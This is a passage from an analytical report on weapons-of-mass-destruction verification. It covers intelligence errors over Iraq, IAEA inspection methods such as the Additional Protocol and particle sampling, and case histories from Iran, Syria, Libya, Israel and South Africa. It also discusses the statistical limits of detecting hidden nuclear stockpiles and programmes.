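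The WMD Commission accepted that suspecting Iraq was reasonable, but found that in 12 years the agencies had not produced one paper on whether Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, though its mandate did not cover how politicians used those judgments. The Butler review likewise found no deliberate distortion, but it found that the British government had pushed judgments to the limits of the intelligence in its published dossier and left out warnings that the intelligence was thin.

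### Why Iraq could not prove its innocence

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders had no good choice about how much to reveal. New admissions confirmed that they had lied and made other governments less willing to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. A full account would have exposed other secrets, such as the work of Saddam Hussein's security services.

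Pauly (2025) finds in *The Art of Coercion* that Iraq's leaders tried to admit only what they thought their opponents already knew. This made each admission look like proof that they were hiding more.

Saddam Hussein could not make his officials open just by ordering it. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer, they still behaved as though they had something to hide after he told them in August 1995 to co-operate fully. The Iraq Survey Group gave more weight to Saddam's fear of Iran, from which he wanted to hide Iraq's weakness. Both explanations can be true. Even his generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, so outsiders could hardly have learned the truth by watching Iraqi officials.

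### How much should one alarm count?

Suppose inspectors have 1,000 suspect sites, and 50 of them hold weapons. A test flags 80 per cent of the sites that hold weapons and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. It will flag 40 sites with weapons and 95 without, so about 30 per cent of the 135 flagged sites hold weapons. The test is fairly accurate, but most of its alarms are false because there are so many more sites without weapons than with them.

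Now suppose inspectors run a second, equally accurate test on the flagged sites, and its errors are independent of the first test's.

| Sites flagged by | Real | Innocent | Share that are real | Real sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first test | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| Both checks | 32 | 9 or 10 | 77% | 18 |

The second check removes most false alarms but misses eight more real sites. If it clears a flagged site, the chance that the site is real falls from 30 to about 9 per cent. Visits by UN inspectors could have served as such a check in Iraq.

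More reports from the same source have much less effect. If a source invents a story and then repeats it, the second report is wrong at the same 95 sites as the first, and the chance stays at 30 per cent. If the second report copies the first 90 per cent of the time and is otherwise independent, the chance rises to only 31 per cent. Curveball's reports should therefore have counted as little more than a single report.

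Checks that seem separate may depend on each other. Satellite images showed that some buildings Curveball described existed, but this confirmed only that he knew the places. He could have described them whether or not Iraq was making germ weapons there.

The result also depends on the share of sites that are real, which nobody knows in practice. If half were real, 89 per cent of the sites flagged by one test would be real. Iraq's history led analysts to assume a high share from the start, so weak evidence seemed enough to them.

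### False alarms and misses

How strong the evidence must be depends on what a government plans to do with it. If it bombed every site flagged by the first test, it would hit 95 innocent sites to destroy 40 real ones. That makes sense only if leaving a real site alone does at least 2.4 times as much harm as bombing an innocent one. After two independent checks, that threshold falls to about 0.3. Inspecting an innocent site does far less harm than bombing it, so a 30 per cent chance that a site is real can justify an inspection when it would not justify an air strike.

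U.S. suspicions about Kumchang-ri led to nine months of negotiations and some aid for potato farming. The Iraq war killed well over 100,000 people, but the mistaken intelligence may not be responsible for all of those deaths, because historians disagree about why the United States invaded. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into those who stress fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorism and those who stress the aim of extending American power. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, the main motive was to stop Iraq from building the nuclear bomb it was suspected of pursuing. If so, better intelligence might have prevented the war.

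False alarms also make later warnings harder to believe. In August 2013 Britain's parliament voted against military action over the sarin attack at Ghouta, and the prime minister said that Iraq had poisoned public opinion.

Missing a real weapons programme can be as serious as a false alarm. Iraq might have built a nuclear bomb in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, which led to inspections, and the Soviet Union prepared to make germ weapons by the ton. A miss can also lead to a later false alarm. American analysts failed to see how advanced Iraq's nuclear programme was before 1991, and in 2002 they worried about underestimating Iraq again.

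## How did inspection change after Iraq, and has it worked?

Since Iraq, the IAEA has gained the right to ask about much more of a country's nuclear work, to visit places the country has not declared, and to test them for traces of uranium and plutonium. Inspectors are now much better at working out what happened at a suspect site, but they still depend on others to tell them where to look. In Iran and Syria, the first disclosures of hidden plants came from exiles, intelligence agencies or the state itself.

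### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's board made some changes quickly, under agreements already in force. In 1992 it confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared places. It also asked states to report a new plant when they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, call this reporting rule the most important of the early changes. The agency also dropped its reluctance to use intelligence. In February 1993 it showed its board American satellite photographs of North Korea's suspected waste building, and it later bought commercial satellite images.

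Other changes needed new legal authority, which the board approved in May 1997 as the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, its factories for equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice. They may give only two hours' notice for some inspections of declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

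Inspectors may also ask to visit any other location in the country, but their rights there are weaker. Baker notes that they must begin with environmental sampling, and that a state that cannot let them in only has to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them at a nearby place or by other means.

To reduce the cost to industry, negotiators left several measures out of the protocol. States must routinely report exports of specialised nuclear equipment but not imports, and the lists of reportable equipment omit dual-use items and equipment for making the bomb itself. Under the protocol, Iraq would have had to report assembling calutrons. Supplier countries would have had to report exporting parts specially designed for calutrons, but not general-purpose equipment that Iraq could adapt for the same use.

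The protocol is also voluntary. North Korea and Assad's Syria never brought it into force. Iran signed it in December 2003 but never ratified it, and applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

### From a cotton wipe to a single particle

Inspectors began wiping surfaces after the Gulf War because they could not take ordinary samples from a bombed Iraqi plant. They rubbed damaged items with cotton towels and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched, according to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*. The method works because every process releases a little material, however well its operators seal it.

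An inspector now carries a sealed kit with gloves, bags and six to ten cotton wipes, each 10 centimetres square. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, in Austria, screens the used wipes and replaces the names of the country and site with a code. It then sends the wipes to partner laboratories, along with samples of known content to test the laboratories' accuracy. The agency analyses over 400 samples a year and can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*.

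Laboratories can analyse a wipe in bulk or particle by particle. Bulk analysis measures all the material together, which is more sensitive but gives only an average. Particle analysis examines individual specks, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across. One method fires a beam of ions at a speck to knock charged atoms off it, then sorts the atoms by weight in a magnetic field, much as a calutron does. *Secondary Ion Mass Spectral Imaging of Metals and Alloys* describes a test in which an automatic search using this method found about 2,200 uranium particles in a sample of mixed enrichments.

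Suppose a wipe holds 99 particles of natural uranium and one of the same weight enriched to 90 per cent. The average enrichment is about 1.6 per cent, which could be mistaken for a harmless mixture. Particle analysis would reveal the weapons-grade particle. It can also show whether the material has been in a reactor, how it was processed and sometimes how old it is.

But inspectors cannot tell from a particle how much material was present, and the particle may have arrived on second-hand equipment. They also need to know which building to wipe. They could instead test air, water and soil across a region, which the Additional Protocol allows if the board approves the method. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) reports that an earlier IAEA assessment found regional testing too expensive. Analysts would have to trace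 faint signals back through wind and water to an unknown source, and states might fear that the samples would expose their other activities.

### Natanz and the Kalaye workshop

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Some analysts believe that Western intelligence agencies already knew of the site. The exiles described it as a fuel factory, but in December Albright's institute used satellite images to publicly identify it as an enrichment plant.

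IAEA officials visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant, next to underground halls meant for some 50,000. Iran argued that it had not yet been required to declare the site, because it had never accepted the 1992 reporting rule and no uranium had arrived. It also said it had developed its centrifuges without testing them on uranium. If both claims had been true, Iran might have broken no safeguards rule at Natanz.

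Inspectors disproved the second claim at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran that the exiles had also named. Iran kept them from taking wipe samples there until August 2003, and by then it had substantially rebuilt the interior. The samples still contained enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye between 1998 and 2002, tests it should have reported.

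Some of the particles at Kalaye and Natanz were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran might already have made material close to weapons grade. Iran blamed contaminated parts bought abroad. In 2005 the IAEA compared the particles with samples from Pakistani centrifuge parts, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation. The sampling had correctly exposed the secret tests, but without this comparison it could have led to a false accusation.

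### Fordow

Iran itself told the IAEA about its next enrichment plant in a letter of 21 September 2009. American, British and French intelligence agencies had been watching the site in a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and Iran had probably learned that they knew about it. The leaders of the three countries announced the plant's existence four days after the letter.

Inspectors arrived in October and found a plant with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none yet installed. Iran said it had begun the project in 2007, after returning to the old reporting rule, a step the IAEA did not accept. Satellite images showed earlier construction at the site, which cast doubt on Iran's date.

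Once Fordow was a declared site, inspectors could monitor it directly. In January 2023 they took wipe samples there that contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 per cent. Iran called this an unintended fluctuation. The samples could not show whether it was, but they alerted inspectors within weeks to a change in the plant.

### Uranium traces at undeclared places

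In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear papers from a warehouse in Tehran. That September Israel's prime minister said publicly that another warehouse, at Turquzabad, stored nuclear equipment. Satellite images showed containers leaving and people scraping the ground. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium.

In January 2020, the IAEA asked to visit two more places. Iran refused until that summer, although it was then applying the Additional Protocol and its 24-hour rule. Samples from both places also contained processed uranium. Iran suggested that saboteurs had planted some of the traces, but never gave an explanation that the agency found credible.

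In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that a warehouse at Turquzabad and two other sites had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, and it could not find out where the contents went. Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol for more than two of those years, but the tip that exposed the warehouse came from Israel. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, just before Israeli and American bombing cut inspectors off from Iran's enriched uranium.

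### Syria's reactor

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir el-Zour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. American officials said publicly on 24 April 2008 that it had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help (Malvisi, 2026, *What the IAEA's latest findings reveal about Assad's secret nuclear program*). Intelligence agencies therefore made the first disclosure, and inspectors had to investigate a building that had already been destroyed.

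By the time IAEA inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. But the agency reported in November that their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said these came from Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought this unlikely, and weapons that contain uranium normally use depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Syria refused further visits to the site, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.

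The proof came only after Assad fell. On 17 July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about another hidden site, and in August inspectors had to tear down walls there to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that about 55 tonnes was in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. Analysts had estimated that the reactor needed about 50 tonnes of fuel, and had wondered for years where it was.

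The inspectors also confirmed that newly uncovered cooling equipment at Deir el-Zour was consistent with a reactor. The agency then formally established that Syria had failed to report the reactor, a fuel factory and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Inspectors had been right about the reactor, but the fuel stayed hidden for almost 19 years after the bombing, until Syria revealed it.

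### What "no known failure" can prove

Baker's 2023 review of nuclear verification systems found that the strongest of each kind had no known major failures: IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, inspections under the later American and Russian missile treaties, and the worldwide sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests. Safeguards without the protocol missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and suspicious purchases by South Korea.

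Even the older system seems to have protected declared material well. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these safeguards. States that wanted weapons pursued them at other sites, which suggests that inspections deterred them from cheating at declared ones.

A perfect detection record is strong evidence only if the system has faced enough violations. The sensor network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. But a network that caught only 61 per cent of tests would still catch six in a row about one time in 20, so six successes alone can't rule out a fairly high miss rate. It would take 29 detections in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system misses fewer than one violation in ten. The case for the sensor network also rests on scientists' calculations of how far the shock from an explosion travels.

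The Additional Protocol has had far fewer tests. Baker calls it "nearly untested" against secret weapons work and counts Iran as the only known case of a state pursuing a weapons programme while applying the protocol. A system that caught only half of all violations would have a 50% chance of a perfect record after one test. Iran is also a doubtful success, because inspectors mostly found traces of old work, and did so after a tip. Turquzabad may count as a miss, but nobody outside Iran knows what Iran stored there, so it is unclear whether it would be a "major" one.

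States also choose whether to accept the protocol, so those with the most to hide can stay out. The lack of known violations among members may mean that the protocol deters cheating, that honest states are more likely to join, or that some cheating remains undiscovered. Baker argues that few successful bomb programmes could stay secret for long, because states want others to fear their weapons and new leaders sometimes reveal old secrets. This argument is persuasive for finished bombs but less so for an unfinished reactor or a store of uranium, as Syria showed.

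### Rights that nobody uses

On paper, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger than anything in the Additional Protocol. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But the state can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before letting them into the suspect area, which is long enough to move small items.

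As far as the public record shows, no member has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. A member that requests one risks exposing its intelligence sources, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. In Syria, governments relied on special decisions and investigating teams instead. Some states may have answered questions privately to avoid a challenge inspection, but outsiders cannot measure this.

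The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so there is no inspection record to judge. Members exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but nobody checks the reports. In 2022 Russia became the first member to use its right to complain to the Security Council, alleging that the United States was backing biological weapons work in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation.

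### Does AI help concealers or inspectors more?

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between tools for hiding a nuclear programme and tools for finding one. AI could help a state hide a programme by replacing scarce experts and guiding the manufacture of parts that export controls would otherwise block. It could also help others find the programme by searching satellite images, trade records and sensor data.

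The model starts detection tools at 50 points and concealment tools at 20, and the gap between the two scores sets the chance that a secret programme escapes notice. Concealment tools improve continuously and then level off, while detection tools improve in occasional jumps, as they did after Iraq. Allison and Herzog assume one attempt at a secret weapons programme every 20 years on average, and calculate the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

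| Initial doubling time of concealment tools | Detection improves at its past pace | Large, early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

Investment in detection hardly helps in the fastest case. If more states also seek a bomb because detection is poor, the chance in that case rises to 76 per cent without the investment and 59 per cent with it. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to restrict the concealment tools or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

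That conclusion depends heavily on the limits Allison and Herzog chose. Concealment can reach 120 points, but detection stops at 82 even with the large investment, so concealers who improve quickly must win. If AI improved detection as continuously as concealment, the result could be very different. The starting scores also make detection today almost certain. The model leaves out how long detection takes, although Iran tested centrifuges at Kalaye for years before inspectors found out. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast.

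There is some practical evidence that AI can help detectors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* reports that, in a two-year pilot project, researchers used machine learning to search more than four million public trade records and found 50 new leads on risky nuclear trade. The US government added at least ten entities identified during the project to an export control list. The summary gives no false alarm rate, which matters when a search covers millions of mostly innocent transactions. Such a search might have helped detect Iran's foreign purchases, but it would have been less useful for finding fuel rods already behind a wall in Syria.

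## Are stockpiles harder to find than factories?

Stockpiles are usually harder to find, because a finished stockpile can sit for decades in an ordinary building, while a factory needs power, supplies and staff for as long as it runs. But a state must first make or buy whatever it stores, so inspectors can sometimes infer from old records that something is missing. In the largest nuclear states, the errors in those records are big enough to hide hundreds of bombs, and even with accurate records, inspectors would still not know which building to search.

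### What each needs to keep going

The US National Academies, in *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), estimated what a state would need to make ten bombs' worth of material a year in secret. To make plutonium, it would need a reactor giving off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared sensors on satellites could detect. To make highly enriched uranium, it would need about 10,000 centrifuges, 10,000 square metres of floor space and 300 kilowatts of power, as much power as many large commercial buildings use. Either route would also require 40 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium a year and at least several hundred people.

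A stockpile needs almost none of this. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons. Instruments can detect the radiation only within about 100 metres, and shielding is easy. Containers of plutonium or uranium need little or no maintenance. Finished weapons need new batteries and other parts from time to time, but technicians could replace these without attracting attention, and ordinary vans could carry the weapons. Purpose-built bunkers are easy to recognise from above, so a state hiding weapons would choose something like a warehouse in an industrial estate.

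The academies thought that the surest way to find a hidden store was through somebody who knew about it, so the number of people who know matters a great deal. Suppose each of them has a one in 1,000 chance of talking in any year, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance that at least one talks is 95 per cent for a factory with 300 staff, but only about 10 per cent for a store with ten guards.

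### Missiles in East Germany and shells in Libya

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union declared 239 SS-23s, a mobile missile covered by the treaty, and had destroyed them by late 1989. In early 1990, a few months after the fall of the Berlin Wall, East Germany disclosed that it had two dozen more. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some too. Soviet officials said they had handed these missiles over before signing the treaty, which did not bind their allies. The United States accused the Soviet Union of bad faith for not mentioning the transfers during the negotiations.

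The Soviet declaration may have accurately listed what the Soviet Union itself still held. If American inspectors had known how many SS-23s the factories had made, they could have subtracted the number destroyed and asked where the rest were. But the treaty only required the Soviet Union to list existing missiles, so it didn't have to disclose how many it had produced.

Libya's breach was clearer. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared thousands of empty bombs and its mustard gas in bulk containers, but no filled munitions. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, the new authorities reported several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard. OPCW inspectors had been visiting the country for years without learning of them.

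A material balance might not have exposed the shells either. An artillery shell holds only a few kilograms of mustard, so several hundred would hold perhaps one or two tonnes. Libya had declared more than 20 tonnes, and production records for a secret weapons plant could easily be wrong by one or two.

In both cases, as with the munitions Syria hid until 2026, the stock came to light after political upheaval in the country that held it.

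### How records can reveal a missing stock

Inspectors have the best chance of inferring a hidden stock when they can check production records against physical evidence. The National Academies give the example of a plant that makes weapons-grade uranium. For every 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium that go in, 4 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium come out. The natural uranium contains 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, of which 3.6 end up in the weapons-grade uranium and 3.5 in the depleted uranium.

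If the state declares only 3 kilograms of product and hides the fourth, its accounts are 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235 short. It could claim that the missing uranium-235 is in the leftovers, but inspectors can open the storage cylinders and measure the contents. It could also forge the records of how much uranium went into the plant. Laboratories should be able to detect recent changes to old paper records, but electronic records may be impossible to authenticate.

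For plutonium, inspectors can test the reactor itself. Neutrons change impurities such as titanium in a reactor's graphite blocks. By measuring the change, scientists may be able to estimate the reactor's lifetime plutonium production to within about 2 per cent.

South Africa allowed the most thorough check of this kind. In March 1993 it announced that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. It gave the IAEA a history of the programme and a list of the people involved, and let inspectors visit any relevant place. The inspectors used the enrichment plant's records to recalculate its output day by day. The result matched South Africa's declaration to within 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about 5 per cent of the total.

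The official accounts had recorded too little uranium-235 in the depleted uranium, which could have looked like a sign of hidden bomb material. Measurements of sample cylinders confirmed that the missing uranium-235 was there. The IAEA decided that the extra confidence from testing all 600 or so cylinders would not justify the cost. It found no evidence of hidden material. But even with a small, short-lived programme and a very open government, an uncertainty of about 25 kilograms remained, which the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb.

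### Baseline uncertainty

Baseline uncertainty is the error in the estimate of what a state already had when monitoring began. Suppose a state has made 100 tonnes of plutonium, and inspectors know the total to within 2 tonnes either way. If the state declares 98 tonnes and hides 2, the hidden stock can fall within the margin of error. Inspectors could monitor every reactor perfectly for the next 20 years and learn only that the state had made no more plutonium. A count of AI chips at the start of an agreement would also have some error.

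But the state cannot safely hide the full 2 tonnes, because it does not know whether the inspectors' estimate will be too high or too low. The academies treat a declaration as suspicious if it falls below the range that inspectors are 95 per cent confident contains the true figure. They calculate that a state hiding 0.4 tonnes would escape suspicion 94 per cent of the time. The same method gives the other figures in the table, assuming the errors in the inspectors' estimates follow a bell curve.

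| Amount hidden out of 100 tonnes | Share of the 2-tonne error | Chance of escaping suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 tonnes | One fifth | 94% |
| 1 tonne | Half | 84% |
| 2 tonnes | All of it | 50% |
| 3 tonnes | One and a half times | 16% |

A state that wants to be confident of going undetected can therefore hide an amount equal to only about a fifth of the error. A state willing to risk detection could try to hide more. The same test would also wrongly flag an honest state about one time in 40.

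### The academies' estimate of hidden nuclear stocks

To estimate how much real states could hide, the academies assumed that the accounts would be wrong by at least 2 per cent for plutonium and 4 per cent for highly enriched uranium. These assumptions do not seem pessimistic given the United States' own accounts. The country was trying to count its plutonium accurately, yet its estimate of all it had acquired was 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5 per cent, higher than the amount it could find or explain. That is enough for 350 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb.

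The academies applied these percentages to published estimates of each country's stocks from 2004, then judged how many bombs' worth of material each state could confidently keep out of its accounts.

| State | Error in the accounts, in bombs' worth | Material it could confidently hide |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 2,000 | Several hundred weapons' worth |
| United States | About 1,400 | Several hundred weapons' worth |
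| France, Britain and China | 40 to 60 each | One or two dozen weapons' worth each |
| Pakistan, Israel and India | 1 or 2 each | At most one or two weapons' worth each |

Some figures in the last column are more than a fifth of the error because an experienced state can make a bomb with less material than the IAEA assumes.

The estimate assumes that inspectors' errors are as likely to be too high as too low, though the academies concede that some bias is inevitable. It also leaves out every other way to find a stock, such as a defector or a forged logbook, so the real chance of detection should be higher. But it assumes inspectors can see detailed production records, which none of these states has fully opened to foreigners. The country figures are also out of date. The academies put the error for North Korea at less than one bomb, but North Korea now has at least three enrichment plants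 whose output no inspector has measured.

Knowing how much material a state has may not be enough to work out how many weapons it has. Suppose a state truthfully declares 500 kilograms of plutonium and says it is all in 100 weapons. If each weapon actually contains 4 kilograms instead of 5, the state has 100 kilograms left over, enough for another 25. Governments keep the amount in each weapon highly secret. The academies expected such doubts to shrink as states dismantled weapons and handed over the contents, but thought the possibility of a significant hidden stock could remain for decades.

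### Could a hidden factory escape too?

The academies gave no similar figure for secret production. They judged that a complete weapons programme "very likely would not escape early detection", mainly because American intelligence had learned of every known programme well before it produced a bomb. That record covers only programmes that were eventually discovered, and the academies described it generously. They counted Iraq as a success because the coalition bombed its main sites in 1991, but the pilots who destroyed the calutron plant at Tarmiya did not know what it was.

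Later cases are mixed. Intelligence agencies identified Syria's reactor before it began operating, but North Korea installed 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon without any outsider publicly reporting it.

Air samplers would also struggle to find a centrifuge plant. The academies cite a 1999 study by an IAEA group of a network of 26 stations in the Middle East. The stations would very probably detect a plant extracting plutonium anywhere in the most suitable parts of a million square kilometres. A centrifuge plant making one bomb's worth a year might release no more than a gram of uranium in that time, and the same stations could detect it over only a tiny fraction of the area.

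A state with a hidden stock of bomb material would not need a reactor or an enrichment plant. The academies thought it much more likely that such a state could assemble new weapons unnoticed, because it could do the work in almost any large building.

### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Inspectors can also lose track of a stock they have measured accurately. When Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency estimated the other 8 kilograms from information Iran had supplied and the plants' past operation. Even if those 8 kilograms did not exist, the total would be wrong by less than 2 per cent. With further enrichment, the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs.

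On the day the attacks began, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that Iran must report any transfer, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency stopped its inspections, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its staff for safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending co-operation with the agency.

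The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that by February 2026 inspectors had returned to almost all the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September.

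Iran stored some of the uranium in tunnels at Isfahan before the 2025 war. The stock probably survived the bombing that June, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic near the tunnel entrance in satellite images, but could not tell from them whether anyone was moving uranium. Grossi said in March that a significant amount was probably still there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November he said the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was, Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) reported. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of such uranium within a month, but by early December 2026 it had not been able to check the stock for almost 18 months.

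The IAEA has also been unable to inspect a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared the day before the 2025 attacks. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains uranium. The agency has not been able to check the workshops that make Iran's centrifuges since February 2021, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. A state that starts with uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs far fewer centrifuges to reach weapons grade than one that starts with natural uranium.

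Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack it, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has reason to worry that information about the uranium's location could help an attacker, but its safeguards agreement does not let it withhold access on those grounds. At the agency's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The United States has also offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

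## How often were hidden programmes found, and how long did it take?

In 15 documented cases, outsiders took about eight years on average to establish what a state was hiding, with delays ranging from under two years to 19. All 15 were eventually exposed, so they cannot show what share of hidden programmes outsiders find. This report has already described twelve of them, in Iraq, Iran, Syria, North Korea, Libya and the Soviet Union. The other three are Israel's Dimona reactor, South Africa's bombs and Libya's centrifuges.

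### Israel's reactor at Dimona

Israel hid its nuclear project at Dimona from the United States, which opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, though the project broke no treaty because the NPT did not yet exist. In 1955, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion ordered a secret study of how Israel could build the means to make a bomb. France agreed to help in 1957, and construction began in the Negev desert in early 1958. According to Cohen and Burr's *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015), Israel also bought a small American research reactor and built it openly at another site, partly to disguise the larger project.

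By April 1958, American agencies had relevant information about Israel's reactor site in the desert. In mid-1959 they discounted a report about the site because other claims in it were plainly false. In July 1960 an American company official told US diplomats that Israel was building a reactor there. When the US ambassador flew near the site in a helicopter that September, his Israeli host said it was a textile plant.

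The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* credits the final proof to Henry Gomberg, an American nuclear scientist advising Israel's atomic energy commission. He concluded from his conversations there that Israel had a large secret project. On 8 December 1960 an American intelligence estimate stated that making plutonium for weapons was at least one of the project's main purposes.

Cohen and Burr think American pressure on France and Norway, which supplied the reactor's heavy water, might have ended the project if the discovery had come a year or two earlier. By December, President Eisenhower had only weeks left in office, and Israel finished the reactor.

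Knowledge of Dimona spread unevenly and did not last. An American report of December 1960 correctly said that the site would include a plutonium extraction plant, but all known later American reports treated this as unsettled until the late 1960s, according to Burr and Cohen's *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (2024). The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* reports that West Germany's foreign intelligence service still had no proof of Israeli nuclear weapons in 1985.

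### South Africa's bombs

In 1977 South Africa prepared a site for a nuclear test. American intelligence missed the preparations, according to *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018). But other governments evidently noticed, because a Washington Post article that August, included on a Nuclear Policy 101 reading list, described how Western countries and the Soviet Union had acted to "defuse" a South African test.

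South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, told American leaders in 1981 that his country had expanding nuclear "capacities". The United States still had little concrete information about the weapons programme, and South Africa revealed its bombs only in March 1993, after it had dismantled them. The political scientist Vipin Narang attributes this partly to American intelligence having a poor view of the southern hemisphere. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, he calls South Africa the only state that hid a bomb programme to the end without a powerful protector.

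South Africa could count as either a success or a failure of detection. Outsiders had good reason to suspect a bomb programme 16 years before the announcement but did not know about the finished weapons.

### Libya's centrifuges

Libya first told the IAEA that it had decided in 1995 to seek centrifuges from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani supplier who also helped North Korea. Members of Khan's network contradicted this, and Libya then admitted that the contacts had begun about a decade earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

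In a 2008 report, the IAEA traced the work back further, to a foreign expert who helped Libya from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. Khan offered his technology in January 1984, but Libya thought it too demanding. Libya renewed contact in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. It later ordered 10,000 of a better model, but the parts that arrived did not include the rotors.

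Libya had a research reactor under safeguards throughout this period, but inspectors did not discover the centrifuge work. American and British spies discovered it by penetrating Khan's network, and by 2000 they knew that he was sending centrifuge equipment to Libya. George Tenet, who then led the CIA, later wrote that the agency had to hold off acting so that it could trace the whole network.

Libya secretly approached Britain in March 2003 and offered to discuss its weapons, but held back the details. On 3 October, authorities in an Italian port removed thousands of centrifuge parts from the BBC China, a ship bound for Libya. Libya admitted to having a nuclear weapons programme when American and British experts visited in early December, and on 19 December it announced that it would give the programme up, according to *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017).

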